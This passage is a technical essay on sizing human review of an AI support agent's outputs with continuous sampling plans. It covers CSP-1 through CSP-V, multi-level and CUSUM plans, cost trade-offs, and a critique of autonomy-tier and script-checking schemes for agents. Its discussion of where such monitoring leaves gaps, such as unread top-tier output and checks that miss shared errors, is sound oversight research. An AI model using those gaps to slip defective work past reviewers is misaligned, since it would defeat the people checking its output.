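If the agent is good, sampling less saves a great deal of reading. At a defect rate of 1 percent, the reviewer reads about 540 tasks a week with the first pair and about 38 with the last, though the AOQL is nearly the same. For any defect rate below the AOQL, a team can make the AFI as small as it likes by lowering *f* and raising *i* enough to keep the AOQL the same.

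A team that samples 1 task in 100 releases an average of 99 defective ones before it catches one. If the defect rate has jumped to 10 percent, those 99 go out within a week. The plan can still meet its AOQL because the long full inspection that follows lowers the average defect rate, but that may not satisfy the customers who received the 99.

Dodge therefore added a second requirement, a limit on the chance of missing a jump. In Hryniewicz's notation, *p*ᵣ is an unacceptable defect rate, *N* is a number of units and *α* is the largest acceptable chance that the reviewer samples from *N* units without finding a defect after the rate has jumped to *p*ᵣ:

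(1 − *f p*ᵣ)ᴺ ≤ *α*.

This determines *f*, and the design equations then give *i*. Suppose the team accepts a 5 percent chance of missing a jump to 10 percent for a whole day. With *N* = 200, the sampling fraction must be at least 0.149. If the team rounds this up to 0.15, an AOQL of 2 percent requires a clearance number of 43. Under the existing settings, the team would miss such a jump for a whole day about 13 percent of the time.

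A limit on review load pulls the other way. Hryniewicz describes a method by the Russian statisticians Shor and Pakhomov (1973), who fixed the AFI at the point where the defect rate equals the AOQL. If *α* is now the largest acceptable AFI at that point, their equations are approximately

*i* = (1/*α* − 1)(1 − AOQL) / (*e* × AOQL) and 1/*f* − 1 = (1/*α* − 1) / (1 − AOQL)ⁱ,

where *e* is 2.718. For an AOQL of 2 percent and a load of at most a quarter of the tasks, these give a clearance number of 54 and a sampling fraction of 1 in 10. Cutting the load to 15 percent takes a clearance number of 102 and a sampling fraction of about 1 in 45. The team would then miss a jump to 10 percent for a full day almost two times in three.

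The two requirements can conflict, and a team that finds no acceptable pair has to accept a higher AOQL, a heavier review load or slower detection. Slower detection seems the worst of these, because a plan loses much of its value if it takes too long to detect that the defect rate has crossed the break-even point.

Wang (1998), in *Minimum average fraction inspected for short-run CSP-1 plan*, instead looks for the plan that meets the AOQL with the least inspection when the defect rate *p* is known and above the AOQL. For long runs, the solution follows from the formulas already given. The reviewer must read at least 1 − AOQL/*p* of the units to keep the AOQ at or below the AOQL, and reads exactly that share if the plan's AOQ peaks at the actual defect rate. With a defect rate of 4 percent and an AOQL of 2 percent, the minimum is half the tasks, which a clearance number of 48 and a sampling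 fraction of about 1 in 8 achieve. This criterion is useful when a team only has to meet a limit set by contract, though on cost alone the support agent's team would do better with full review at that defect rate.

ASTM also restricts the sampling fraction by volume. For a production interval (normally a shift, and at most a day) of 91 to 500 units, the smallest fraction allowed is 1/7. At 200 tasks a day, the support agent's fraction of 1/10 would be too small. The nearest permitted pairs have clearance numbers of 47, for an AOQL of 1.90 percent, and 31, for an AOQL of 2.90 percent. The standard also recommends a higher sampling fraction and a lower clearance number if inspectors would otherwise sit idle. A reviewer hired for the whole day costs the same whether they read 20 tasks or 29.

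### Letting costs choose

A team that has estimated its costs can compare settings by cost. For an agent that spends half its time at a defect rate of 1 percent and half at 10 percent, the existing settings cost about $11,200 per 1,000 tasks. Raising the clearance number to 100 while keeping the sampling fraction at 1 in 10 lowers the cost to about $10,650 and the AOQL to about 1.1 percent.

The improvement is greater when the two rates are harder to tell apart. If the higher rate is 4 percent, a clearance number of 100 raises the saving over full review from less than 2 percent to about 14 percent. At 4 percent, the agent completes 100 clean tasks in a row only about one time in 59, so the reviewer stays in full inspection for most of the time the agent is bad, and AFI at that rate rises from 46 to 87 percent.

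Raising the clearance number from 50 to 100 means more reading when the agent is good. At a 1 percent defect rate, the AFI rises from 15.5 to 23 percent, and the mean length of a full inspection from 65 tasks to 173. The extra reading is justified here because a bad reply costs so much more than a review. On these figures, a clearance number of 50 is too low for the support agent, and something nearer 100 is worth trying. The calculation leaves out the cost of each switch between rates, which hardly matters if the agent changes every few months but would if it changed every few days.

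The cost of a switch matters when choosing the sampling fraction. In the same calculation, lowering the fraction saves reading at 1 percent and barely affects the result at 10 percent. But each time the agent deteriorates during a sampling phase, an average of 1/*f* − 1 defective tasks go out before the reviewer catches one. At 450 dollars saved per catch, the missed savings are about 4,000 dollars with a fraction of 1 in 10 and about 22,000 dollars with 1 in 50, before subtracting the cost of the reviews the team skipped.

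Setting the clearance number and sampling fraction requires knowing roughly which defect rates to expect, and the plan's own records can help. ASTM estimates the defect rate as the number of defective units found divided by the number inspected. In *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, Decrouez and Robinson examined this estimate for Australia's agriculture department, which uses such plans on low-risk goods arriving at the border. They found that the estimate can be biased when the inspector calculates it at the end of a cycle, because what the inspector has found determines when the cycle ends. For CSP-1, the main part of the bias is *p* *q*ⁱ(*q* − *ip*) divided by the number of cycles.

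For the support agent at 1 percent, the bias after five cycles is about 0.06 percentage points, much smaller than the standard error of about 0.35 points. Five cycles at that rate take more than five weeks and yield only about eight defects, so a team should be cautious about changing its settings based on them.

### When the agent is replaced first

The AFI and the AOQ are long-run averages, and an agent version may not last long enough for them to apply. At a defect rate of 1 percent, one cycle of the support agent's plan takes about 1,065 tasks, which is more than a week's work. If the team installs a new version every week, many versions won't complete a single cycle.

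CSP-1 always starts with full inspection, so early in a run more tasks are reviewed than the long-run average and fewer defective units go out. Hryniewicz describes two ways to calculate the difference. Blackwell (1977) and later McShane and Turnbull (1991) treated the plan as a Markov chain, a system that moves between a fixed set of states with known probabilities. The support agent's plan has 51 states: one for each count of consecutive clean tasks from 0 to 49, and one for sampling. A new version starts at a count of zero. A short program can update the probability of each state after every task, and summing the probability of sampling over the run gives the expected number of tasks handled in the sampling phase.

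Yang (1983), in *A Renewal-Process Approach to Continuous Sampling Plans*, worked with whole cycles instead. Each failed sample ends a cycle and starts an identical one, and renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with such repetitions, gives the expected number of cycles in a run of *N* units. If *μ* is the mean length of a cycle and *σ*² its variance, the approximate AOQ for the run is

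AOQ(*N*) = AOQ + (1/*f* − 1)/(2*N*) × [(*σ*² + *μ*)/*μ*² − 1].

The variance is the sum of (1 − (2*i* + 1)*p* *q*ⁱ − *q*²ⁱ⁺¹)/(*p* *q*ⁱ)² from full inspection and (1 − *fp*)/(*fp*)² from sampling.

For the support agent's first 1,000 tasks at a defect rate of 4 percent, *μ* is 417 and the two parts of the variance are about 17,000 and 62,250. The expression in square brackets comes to −0.543. Multiplying by 9/2,000 gives −0.0024, so the AOQ for the first week is 1.91 percent instead of 2.16. Repeating the calculation at the other two rates gives:

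| Defect rate | Tasks reviewed in the first 1,000 | Tasks reviewed per 1,000 in the long run | Defective tasks released in the first 1,000 | Defective tasks released per 1,000 in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 208 | 155 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 4% | 522 | 461 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| 10% | 962 | 956 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

A team that ignores the correction will have slightly better quality than it expected and noticeably more work. At a 1 percent defect rate, the reviewer reads a third more in the first week than the long-run formula predicts. The gap widens as the run gets shorter. Over the first 200 tasks at a 4 percent defect rate, about 150 need review and about two defective tasks go out, compared with the formula's predictions of 92 and four. Yang's simulations also showed that the long-run AOQ greatly overestimates the AOQ of a short run.

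The short-run correction is small at a few thousand units. Rodriguez and Jeske (2018), in *Short-Run Contexts and Imperfect Testing for Continuous Sampling Plans*, simulated a plan that the US Navy was considering for a batch of 3,200 items, 64 of them defective. The plan had a clearance number of 100 and a sampling fraction of 1 in 5. Over 10,000 simulated batches, inspectors examined an average of 67.4 percent of the items, and the AOQ was 0.66 percent. The long-run formulas gave 65.3 and 0.69 percent, while the short-run formulas of Blackwell and his successors gave 67.3 and 0.65 percent.

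The Navy mainly wanted to know whether to use a clearance number of 30 instead. That change cut inspection to 32 percent of the items and doubled the AOQ to 1.36 percent, a far bigger effect than switching between the short-run and long-run formulas. Rodriguez's honours thesis of the same title (2019) includes the simulation code, which a team could adapt to its own agent. A team can also do a quick check with SQC Online's *Continuous Sampling Calculator*, which takes a clearance number, a sampling fraction, a defect rate and a number of items to look ahead.

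Averages can mislead over a short run because individual weeks vary so much. When 4 percent of the agent's tasks are defective and the plan has settled, an average of 21.6 defective tasks go out each week, with a standard deviation of about 8. A week with 30 is ordinary, although its outgoing defect rate is 3 percent, well above the AOQL. The standard deviation of a 16-week average is about 2 tasks a week, but few teams keep an agent unchanged that long. If a team has promised a customer a quality level for each week or each version, it needs a percentile, such as the level that 95 runs in 100 will meet. McShane and Turnbull published a FORTRAN program that calculates percentiles of the outgoing quality and of the share inspected for a given pair of settings and run length.

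### A smaller clearance number for short runs

A short run has better outgoing quality than the AOQL implies, so a team can lower the clearance number and still meet the limit. CSP-F does this for runs of a fixed length *N*. The inspector follows the CSP-1 rule with a clearance number chosen for that length, and restarts with full inspection after *N* units. If *N* is smaller than the clearance number in the table, the inspector checks every unit.

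The clearance number can be much lower for short runs when the AOQL is strict. For an AOQL of 0.018 percent and a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, ASTM lists a clearance number of 6,050 for runs of more than 300,000 units, 2,671 for runs of 9,001 to 10,000 and 402 for runs of up to 500. *Average Outgoing Quality Limit for Short-Run CSP-1 Plan* (Chen, 2005) gives a numerical method for finding the AOQL at any run length, so a team can use lengths that aren't in the tables.

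The support agent gains much less from a one-week run. By Yang's approximation, a clearance number of 45 with a sampling fraction of 1 in 10 keeps the AOQL for 1,000 tasks at about 2.15 percent. That saves only five tasks on a clean run, which hardly justifies a special plan. For a version that handles only 200 tasks, the clearance number could drop to the low thirties.

The limit in CSP-F is an average over many runs, so it describes a succession of agent versions better than any single version. It also depends on knowing *N* in advance. In ASTM's example, a run planned for 3,000 units is later extended to 4,000. After the first 3,000, the inspector returns to full inspection and uses the clearance number for a run of 1,000. A team that postpones an agent's replacement should do the same.

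Frequent updates require more review under either plan. ASTM requires a return to full inspection when an innovation alters the production process, and a new model or a rewritten set of instructions surely counts as one. Suppose the support agent has a defect rate of 1 percent and the team changes it every day, so each day begins with full inspection. With a clearance number of 50, the reviewer reads about 42 percent of the tasks, compared with 15.5 percent if the agent is never changed. Lowering the clearance number to 33 reduces the share to about 30 percent. Keeping it at 50 but releasing changes once a week reduces the share to 21 percent.

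## Choosing between CSP-1 and the later plans

Under CSP-1, one defective sample returns the whole stream to full inspection, however good the agent's record is. Hryniewicz calls this the plan's weakest point because the workload changes often and abruptly. The support agent's reviewer reads about 20 tasks a day during sampling and 200 a day after a sample fails. At a defect rate of 1 percent, a sample fails about once a week. That rate is below the break-even rate, so each return to full inspection is a false alarm. The reviewer then reads 65 tasks on average before sampling resumes, which, at the costs assumed earlier, costs about 360 dollars more than it saves.

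Most of the later plans relax this rule or reduce the reading in some other way. MIL-STD-1235C, a US military standard from 1988, collected five plans: CSP-1, its short-run version CSP-F, and the newer CSP-2, CSP-T and CSP-V. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1235C, Military Standard* (1988), a page in an online library of military documents, lists the standard as cancelled, and *MIL-STD-1916* names MIL-STD-1235C among the standards it was meant to replace. ASTM's practice keeps the same five plans from the previous edition, and ASTM expects its main users to be manufacturers without clear production lots, such as semiconductor and pharmaceutical companies. For critical defects, such as those likely to endanger people, ASTM permits only CSP-1 and CSP-F. A team should be equally wary of using CSP-2, CSP-T or CSP-V for an agent's most harmful errors.

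### Waiting for a second defect

Dodge and his colleague Torrey published CSP-2 in 1951. When a sampled unit is defective, the reviewer corrects it and keeps sampling at the same rate. The reviewer returns to full inspection only if another defective unit turns up within the next *k* sampled units. Inspectors usually set *k* equal to the clearance number *i*. For the support agent, *k* = 50 sampled tasks take about half a week to accumulate.

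The chance that a second defect appears in time is 1 − *q*ᵏ. For the support agent, this is 39 percent at a defect rate of 1 percent, 87 percent at 4 percent and over 99 percent at 10 percent. Full inspection is therefore unlikely for a good agent and almost certain for a bad one.

To see the effect on the sampling phase, let *m* be the mean number of defective samples the reviewer finds before the phase ends. The reviewer finds one, and then either finds another in time, with probability 1 − *q*ᵏ, or is back at the beginning, with probability *q*ᵏ. So

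*m* = 1 + (1 − *q*ᵏ) + *q*ᵏ*m*,

which gives *m* = (2 − *q*ᵏ)/(1 − *q*ᵏ). Under CSP-1, *m* is always 1. The sampling phase lasts *m*/(*fp*) units on average, and full inspection is the same as before, so the AOQ is

AOQ = *p*(1 − *f*)*q*ⁱ(2 − *q*ᵏ) / [*f*(1 − *q*ⁱ)(1 − *q*ᵏ) + *q*ⁱ(2 − *q*ᵏ)].

With *i* = *k* = 50, *f* = 0.1 and a defect rate of 1 percent, *q*⁵⁰ is 0.605 and the AOQ is 0.88 percent. Since the AFI is 1 − AOQ/*p*, the reviewer reads 11.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 15.5 percent under CSP-1. The same calculation at other rates gives:

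| Defect rate | AFI, CSP-1 | AFI, CSP-2 | AOQ, CSP-1 | AOQ, CSP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5% | 11.6% | 0.84% | 0.88% |
| 4% | 46.1% | 31.4% | 2.16% | 2.74% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 91.5% | 0.44% | 0.85% |

The comparison overstates CSP-2's advantage, because with these settings its AOQL is 2.86 percent instead of 2.16. To bring the limit back to about 2.16 percent at the same sampling fraction, the team must raise *i* and *k* to 67. The reviewer then reads 12.8 percent of the tasks from an agent with a 1 percent defect rate, which removes about a third of the apparent saving.

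CSP-2 is also slower to detect a jump in the defect rate. If the rate jumps to 10 percent, the reviewer has to find two defective samples before full inspection resumes, and by then about 18 defective tasks have gone out, compared with nine under CSP-1. At the support agent's costs, the extra delay loses about 3,150 dollars per jump. CSP-2 saves little in return. For an agent that spends half its time at 1 percent and half at 10 percent, CSP-2 with *i* = *k* = 67 costs about 10,620 dollars per 1,000 tasks, before counting the losses at each jump, while CSP-1 with a clearance number of 67 costs about 10,630.

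The advantage of CSP-2 is therefore mainly that it interrupts work less often. With those two plans and an agent with a 1 percent defect rate, full inspection begins about once every 3,100 tasks under CSP-2 and once every 1,100 under CSP-1. ASTM also recommends CSP-2 because the first defective sample gives a supplier advance warning that extra inspectors may soon be needed. A team with one regular reviewer could use that time to find a second.

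A simpler variant, CSP-C, ends the sampling phase once the total number of defective samples passes a fixed allowance. The rule doesn't depend on how far apart the defects are, although their spacing is useful evidence about the agent. With an allowance of one and the original settings, the support agent's reviewer would read 12.8 percent of tasks at a defect rate of 1 percent, which is more than under CSP-2. At a defect rate of 10 percent, the reviewer would read no more than under CSP-2.

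### Checking the next four units

Hryniewicz notes that CSP-2 gives too little protection when quality suddenly worsens. Dodge and Torrey designed CSP-3 to address this. After finding a defective unit during sampling, the reviewer checks the next four units in a row. If any of them is defective, the reviewer resumes full inspection at once. Otherwise, the reviewer returns to sampling under the CSP-2 rule.

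The four extra checks add little reading. With the same settings as before, the reviewer reads 12.0 percent of tasks from an agent with a 1 percent defect rate, instead of 11.6 percent. The benefit of the checks depends on how the agent's output deteriorates. If the defect rate has risen to 10 percent and defects are independent, the four tasks contain another defect about one time in three, and an average of 15 defective tasks are released before full inspection resumes. If a fault has spoiled half of all tasks, the four checks find another defect 94 percent of the time, and the average falls below ten, almost as low as under CSP-1.

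CSP-3 therefore suits an agent whose usual failure is a sudden breakdown, such as a tool that stops working. It is less use against a fault in one kind of task. If refunds make up a tenth of the queue, the four tasks after a bad refund will include another refund only about one time in three. The reviewer could check the next four refunds instead, although the published formula would no longer apply. The number four is not sacred either; Yang derived the formula for any number of extra checks. (In CSP-4 and CSP-5, Derman and colleagues changed what happens to the block of units around a failed sample.)

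### Reading less as the record improves

A CSP-1 reviewer keeps reading one task in ten even after months without a defect. In 1955 Lieberman and Solomon proposed a multi-level plan, in which the sampling fraction falls as the clean record grows. Mikami reports that they also disliked the abrupt change between partial and full inspection. In their plan, the reviewer starts sampling at a first rate after the usual clean run in full inspection, then moves to a lower rate after each further run of clean samples, down to the last level. After a defective sample, the reviewer goes back one level, so full inspection resumes only after a defect at the first sampling rate.

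Moving back one level at a time after a defect can be dangerously slow. Derman, Littauer and Solomon published three tightened versions in 1957. In one, the reviewer moves back several levels after a defect. In another, MLP-T, the reviewer returns to full inspection after a defect at any level. The most complicated one also lets the reviewer skip levels when moving to lower sampling rates.

The size of each reduction matters as much as the route back. In the original scheme, each rate is the same fraction of the one before, so the support agent would go from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and then 1 in 1,000. Hryniewicz gives the AOQL of MLP-T with no last level as 1 − *f*^(1/*i*), which is 4.5 percent for the support agent's settings, more than twice the AOQL of CSP-1. Below that defect rate, clean runs are common enough for the review rate to keep falling, so the reviewer would eventually read almost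 nothing from an agent with a 4 percent defect rate. Stopping at three levels lowers the AOQ for that agent, but only to about 3.3 percent.

CSP-T, the version in the military standard, is much more cautious. Balamurali, in *Modified Tightened Three Level Continuous Sampling Plan*, describes it as a special case of MLP-T with three levels. Its sampling fractions are *f*, *f*/2 and *f*/4. For the support agent these are 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 40, and here is one possible history with a clearance number of 50 at each level:

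| Tasks | Tasks read | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | All 50 | No defect; the reviewer starts sampling 1 in 10 |
| 51–550 | 50 | No defect; the reviewer moves to 1 in 20 |
| 551–1,550 | 50 | No defect; the reviewer moves to 1 in 40 |
| 1,551–2,350 | 20 | The twentieth sample is defective; full inspection resumes |
| 2,351–2,430 | All 80 | Task 2,380 is defective, and the next 50 are clean |
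| 2,431 onwards | 1 in 10 | The reviewer starts again from the first sampling rate |

By task 2,350, in the third week, the reviewer has read 170 tasks. Under CSP-1, with equally clean samples up to that point, the reviewer would have read 280. But the defective sample cancels every reduction in the sampling rate, and the agent must pass through both higher rates again before the reviewer goes back to reading 1 task in 40.

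*Designing and Analyzing Consumer Protection*, a thesis chapter on three-level plans, gives formulas for the mean length of each phase. With a clearance number of *i* throughout and sampling fractions *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the average numbers of tasks per cycle at the three rates are

(1 − *q*ⁱ)/(*f*₁*p*), *q*ⁱ(1 − *q*ⁱ)/(*f*₂*p*) and *q*²ⁱ/(*f*₃*p*).

At a defect rate of 1 percent, an average cycle has 65 tasks under full inspection and about 395, 478 and 1,464 tasks at the three sampling rates, from highest to lowest. The agent therefore spends about 61 percent of its time at the lowest rate, and the reviewer reads 6.9 percent of the tasks, less than half the share under CSP-1. An agent with a 4 percent defect rate reaches the lowest rate in only about one cycle in 59, so its reviewer reads 42 percent of the tasks. The AOQL rises only slightly, from 2.16 to 2.32 percent.

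At CSP-T's lowest sampling rate, however, an average of 39 defective tasks go out before the reviewer catches one. If the defect rate then jumps to 10 percent, the reviewer has about a 61 percent chance of finding nothing wrong for a day. The delay costs the support agent's team about 10,500 dollars more than under CSP-1. Reading fewer tasks saves about 475 dollars a week while the agent's defect rate is 1 percent, so one such jump cancels 22 weeks of savings. CSP-T makes sense for an agent whose defect rate stays low for much longer than that, or whose errors cost little.

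Looser multi-level plans reduce reading further but let more defective tasks through when the defect rate jumps. If the reviewer used the same three sampling rates but went back only one level after each defect, the share read at a defect rate of 1 percent would fall to 4.1 percent. If the defect rate jumped while the reviewer was sampling at the lowest rate, about 67 defective tasks would go out before full inspection resumed. The plan in the thesis chapter instead returns to full inspection after every defect but allows the two later clearance numbers to be smaller, with half of *i* as one of the standard choices. With runs of 25 instead of 50 at the sampling levels, the support agent's reviewer would read 5.4 percent of tasks at a defect rate of 1 percent, but the AOQ would rise to about 2.66 percent at a defect rate of 4 percent.

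Sackrowitz's 1972 plans have the same long-run results as the multi-level ones if the defect rate is constant, but an agent can skip the first sampling rate if it gets through full inspection without a defect. Mikami's plan drops full inspection. The inspector divides the stream into groups, draws a sample from each, and rejects a group if its sample contains a defect. The sample size then rises or falls depending on earlier results. Mikami wanted a plan that would also work for destructive tests, so it gives up the main advantage of reviewing text over testing ammunition, which is that every item can be inspected without destroying it.

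### Changing the clearance number

A plan can also reward a good record by making full inspection shorter. This is the idea of CSP-V. As in CSP-1, every defective sample sends the reviewer back to full inspection, but a record of superior quality earns a smaller clearance number. (Hryniewicz describes CSP-V differently, as a relative of CSP-2 and CSP-3. ASTM preserves most of the wording of the military standard, so its account seems the safer guide.)

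Suppose that under CSP-V the support agent needs only 25 clean tasks to leave full inspection if the previous sampling phase included at least 50 clean samples. At a defect rate of 1 percent, full inspection then lasts about 43 tasks on average, compared with 65 under CSP-1, and the reviewer reads 13.7 percent of the tasks instead of 15.5 percent. The saving is small, but the reviewer still samples one task in ten and so detects a jump in the defect rate as quickly as under CSP-1. ASTM recommends CSP-V where a lower sampling rate would only leave the inspector idle, as with a salaried reviewer who has plenty of time for 20 tasks a day but struggles when the number suddenly rises to 200.

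The Soviet statistician Belyaev took the opposite approach in 1975, making full inspection longer for a poor agent. His plan starts by requiring *i* clean units. Each unit inspected reduces the number remaining by one, and each defect adds *i* to it, whereas in CSP-1 a defect resets it to *i*. If *p* is less than 1/*i*, on average the number falls and full inspection lasts *i*/(1 − *ip*) units. If *p* is greater than 1/*i*, the number tends to grow, and eventually the agent stays in full inspection permanently.

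With a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, Belyaev's plan needs an *i* of only 24 for an AOQL of 2.16 percent. The reviewer reads 12.8 percent of the tasks at a defect rate of 1 percent, 74 percent at a rate of 4 percent, and eventually everything at a rate of 10 percent. This is close to the all-or-nothing rule from the cost calculation. One defective sample still restarts full inspection, so the plan avoids the slower detection of CSP-2.

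This plan's weakness is that a period of poor quality can keep the reviewer reading every task long after the agent improves. If the agent spends a month at a 10 percent defect rate, the number of tasks to go will grow by about 5,600. Even if someone then repairs the agent and its defect rate falls to 1 percent, the reviewer has to read about 7,400 more tasks in full, which is nearly two months' work. A team using this plan should reset the requirement after every known repair. If the agent's quality recovers for an unknown reason, nothing will prompt a reset, and the team will go on reading far more than it needs to.

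### Using the lengths of clean runs

If a reviewer in full inspection finds a defective task after 49 clean ones, CSP-1 resets the count of clean tasks to zero, just as it would if the defect had come after only one. Two plans by Bourke make better use of the 49 clean tasks by adding up the lengths of clean runs.

The simpler plan is CSP-SUM, from 2003. After each defective unit, the reviewer adds the lengths of the last two clean runs. If the sum is above an upper limit during full inspection, the reviewer switches to sampling and restarts the count. If the sum is below a lower limit during sampling, the reviewer returns to full inspection. With a lower limit of 40, for example, clean runs of 15 and 20 samples end the sampling phase, but runs of 5 and 60 do not. At this limit, the first two defective samples trigger full inspection about 6 percent of the time for an agent with a 1 percent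 defect rate and 93 percent of the time for an agent with a 10 percent defect rate.

Bourke's earlier plan, CSP-CUSUM (2002), keeps a running total. It compares each clean run with a reference length, which depends on an acceptable defect rate *p*ₐ and an unacceptable one *p*ᵣ:

reference length = ln(*p*ᵣ/*p*ₐ) / ln[(1 − *p*ₐ)/(1 − *p*ᵣ)].

For rates of 1 and 4 percent, the reference length is about 45. During sampling, the reviewer subtracts the length of each clean run from 45 and adds the result to the total, which cannot fall below zero. If the limit is 50, runs of 20 and 15 bring the total to 55, and full inspection resumes. If a run of 90 had followed the run of 20 instead, the total would have returned to zero. During full inspection, the reviewer subtracts 45 from the length of each run, so long runs raise the total and eventually bring back sampling. The formula comes from sequential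 testing, a branch of statistics concerned with reaching a decision from as few observations as possible.

Bourke compared plans with equal AOQLs by their average cycle length, which is the mean number of units from the start of one full inspection to the start of the next. In his examples, the shortest cycle over all defect rates was much longer for CSP-CUSUM than for CSP-1 or CSP-2, and CSP-SUM did only slightly worse than CSP-CUSUM. Longer cycles mean fewer interruptions, but if two plans have the same AOQ, the one with longer cycles must release more defective units in each cycle. With the support agent's settings, the shortest cycle under CSP-1 is about 417 tasks, nine of which go out defective. Under CSP-2 with *i* = *k* = 67, it is about 870 tasks, 19 of which go out defective.

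Hryniewicz considers CSP-SUM a valuable option because it is so simple, and favours sequential methods for any future standard. Arithmetic that would have burdened a factory inspector is not a problem for a team that uses software to keep the count. Hryniewicz also wants future plans to begin with sampling, arguing that their main purpose is to confirm that a process is good and to detect when it deteriorates. That may be reasonable for an established production line, but a new agent has no track record, so its team should still begin with full inspection.

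### Schemes in which agents earn autonomy

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a similar idea that doesn't use continuous sampling, in which an agent should earn autonomy separately for each of its skills. In sampling terms, every tier below the top one is full inspection. After a period of observation, a person reviews every draft the agent produces. At the next tier, a person must still approve each output before it has any outside effect. At the top tier, the agent acts alone under automatic monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

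Promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the system has a validated automatic scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorize the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate gets too high or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar.

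As written, the improvement requirement can hold back a flawless agent indefinitely, because an agent with no corrections three windows ago cannot have fewer now. If the window is 50 outputs, an agent with a steady 1 percent defect rate shows an improvement only about 27 percent of the time. The threshold is a looser test than a clean run. If it were 2 percent, an agent with a 4 percent defect rate would meet it in about two windows out of five, but would complete 50 tasks without a defect only about one time in eight.

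The more serious gap is at the top tier, where Weber and Taneja set no share of autonomous outputs that a person must read. As a result, nobody can calculate an AFI or an AOQ, and the scheme states no error guarantee. If people read only the exceptions, a low correction rate may just mean that few outputs reached a reader. They do recognize that a low rate may also come from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. CSP-1 has the same weakness during full inspection, because an output with an overlooked defect still counts toward the clean run.

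The evidence comes from a pilot in which one language model scored another's answers, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. The mean score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 after the system switched techniques. The pilot measured the quality of the answers, but didn't test whether the promotion rule admits the right agents or whether demotion comes soon enough.

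A second paper, *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, September 2026), deals with agents that turn repeated work into scripts, called habits. Each script must pass four checks before it can replace the agent's usual reasoning. The checks confirm that the old method is still available, that the script keeps the existing prohibitions, that it takes much the same steps as the old method, and that it performs well enough in production. A person must also approve the change. Anyone can later withdraw the script without authorization, and the system keeps running some tasks both ways to see whether the results diverge.

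This shadow sampling resembles the sampling phase of CSP-1 but differs in two ways. Its budget is a percentage of what the script saves, so the share of tasks checked depends on the savings rather than on how many errors the team can accept. It also compares the script with the agent's older method, so it misses any mistake that both make.

Weber and Taneja use a formal test of whether a script is worse than the method it replaces. In their trial, the test allowed a margin of five percentage points and a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a script at that margin. This limits the risk of wrongly admitting a script, but not the share of defective work that goes out afterwards. If the support agent's usual method had a 1 percent defect rate, a script with a 5 percent rate would be within the margin but well above break-even.

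The measurements are more informative than those for the apprentice scheme. In a trial on database questions, the system accepted 39 of 40 reworded questions for a script and answered one of the 39 wrongly (2.6 percent). It accepted 50 of 80 questions designed to be near the limits of what the scripts could handle, and answered 13 of the 50 wrongly (26 percent). The check on the script's steps could not have detected 11 of those 13 errors, because it records which tools a script calls but not the values it passes to them. In one case the script looked up the wrong product category and returned 0 when the answer was 19. A reviewer who checks the answers in a random sample might catch such an error.

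Unlike the apprentice scheme, each continuous sampling plan guarantees an AOQL under statistical control, but the evidence for the plans is all calculation, including Bourke's comparisons. The two approaches would combine well. If a person read a random one in ten of an agent's outputs at the top tier, and a defect returned the skill to full review until it produced another 50 consecutive outputs without a defect, the apprentice scheme would have the AOQL of CSP-1. Promotion could still require human authorization, since waiting for it only prolongs full inspection and so lowers the AOQ at any constant defect rate. Demotion should remain automatic, because any delay lets more defective work through.

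### Matching a plan to a worry

For the support agent, CSP-1 with a higher clearance number is still the best starting point. It is easy to explain, and at these costs its quick response to a jump is worth more than the reading the gentler plans save. A team that later wants a lower sampling fraction should follow ASTM's rule for changing settings, which lets an increase in the fraction take effect immediately but delays a decrease, and the larger clearance number that goes with it, until the next full inspection.

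The table compares the plans at the same AOQL, about 2.16 percent, and the same initial sampling fraction, 1 in 10. CSP-2 and CSP-3 have *k* equal to *i*, and the reduced clearance number in CSP-V is half the normal one. Both multi-level plans use rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 40. The last column gives the average number of defective tasks that go out after the defect rate jumps to 10 percent and before full inspection resumes. For plans with several sampling rates, it assumes the plan is at its lowest rate when the jump happens. The figures for Bourke's plans depend on the limits a team chooses.

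| Reviewer's main worry | Plan | Clearance number | Tasks read per 1,000 at a 1% defect rate | Defective tasks released after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden deterioration, or a rule too complicated to follow | CSP-1 | 50 | 155 | 9 |
| Too many false alarms | CSP-2 | 67 | 128 | 18 |
| False alarms, but also sudden breakdowns | CSP-3 | 65 | 130 | 15 |
| Abrupt changes in workload | Multi-level, back one level | 58 | 47 | 67 |
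| Too much reading of an agent with a long good record | CSP-T | 54 | 74 | 39 |
| Long full inspections, with a reviewer otherwise idle | CSP-V | 52 | 139 | 9 |
| A poor agent getting through full inspection by luck | Belyaev's plan | 24 | 128 | 9 |
| Frequent switching, with software to keep the count | CSP-SUM or CSP-CUSUM | Set by run-length limits | Varies | Varies |

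## Dividing a mixed stream by type of task

Every plan described so far treats all tasks as equally likely to be defective, but a real support queue mixes routine requests with hard ones. Suppose 90 percent of the support agent's tasks are routine, with a defect rate of 0.5 percent, and 10 percent are hard, with a defect rate of 20 percent. The reviewer can put both kinds under one CSP-1 plan or give each kind its own.

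### One plan for both kinds

If the two kinds arrive in random order, every new task has the same chance of being defective until somebody looks at what kind it is:

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0245.

The mixed stream is therefore in statistical control with a defect rate of 2.45 percent, and Dodge's formulas apply to it exactly. They would fail if tasks of one kind arrived in blocks, because the defects would then cluster. With a clearance number of 50, *q*⁵⁰ is 0.289, so the AFI is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.289), or 27.7 percent. The AOQ is 2.45 × 0.723, or 1.77 percent, within the AOQL of 2.16 percent.

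But the phase of the plan depends only on earlier tasks, so the reviewer is no more likely to read a hard task than a routine one. About 72 percent of both kinds are released unread, so about 14 percent of the hard tasks (0.723 × 20 percent) reach customers with a defect. The AOQL limits only the average defect rate across everything released, and the rate for any one kind of task can exceed it.

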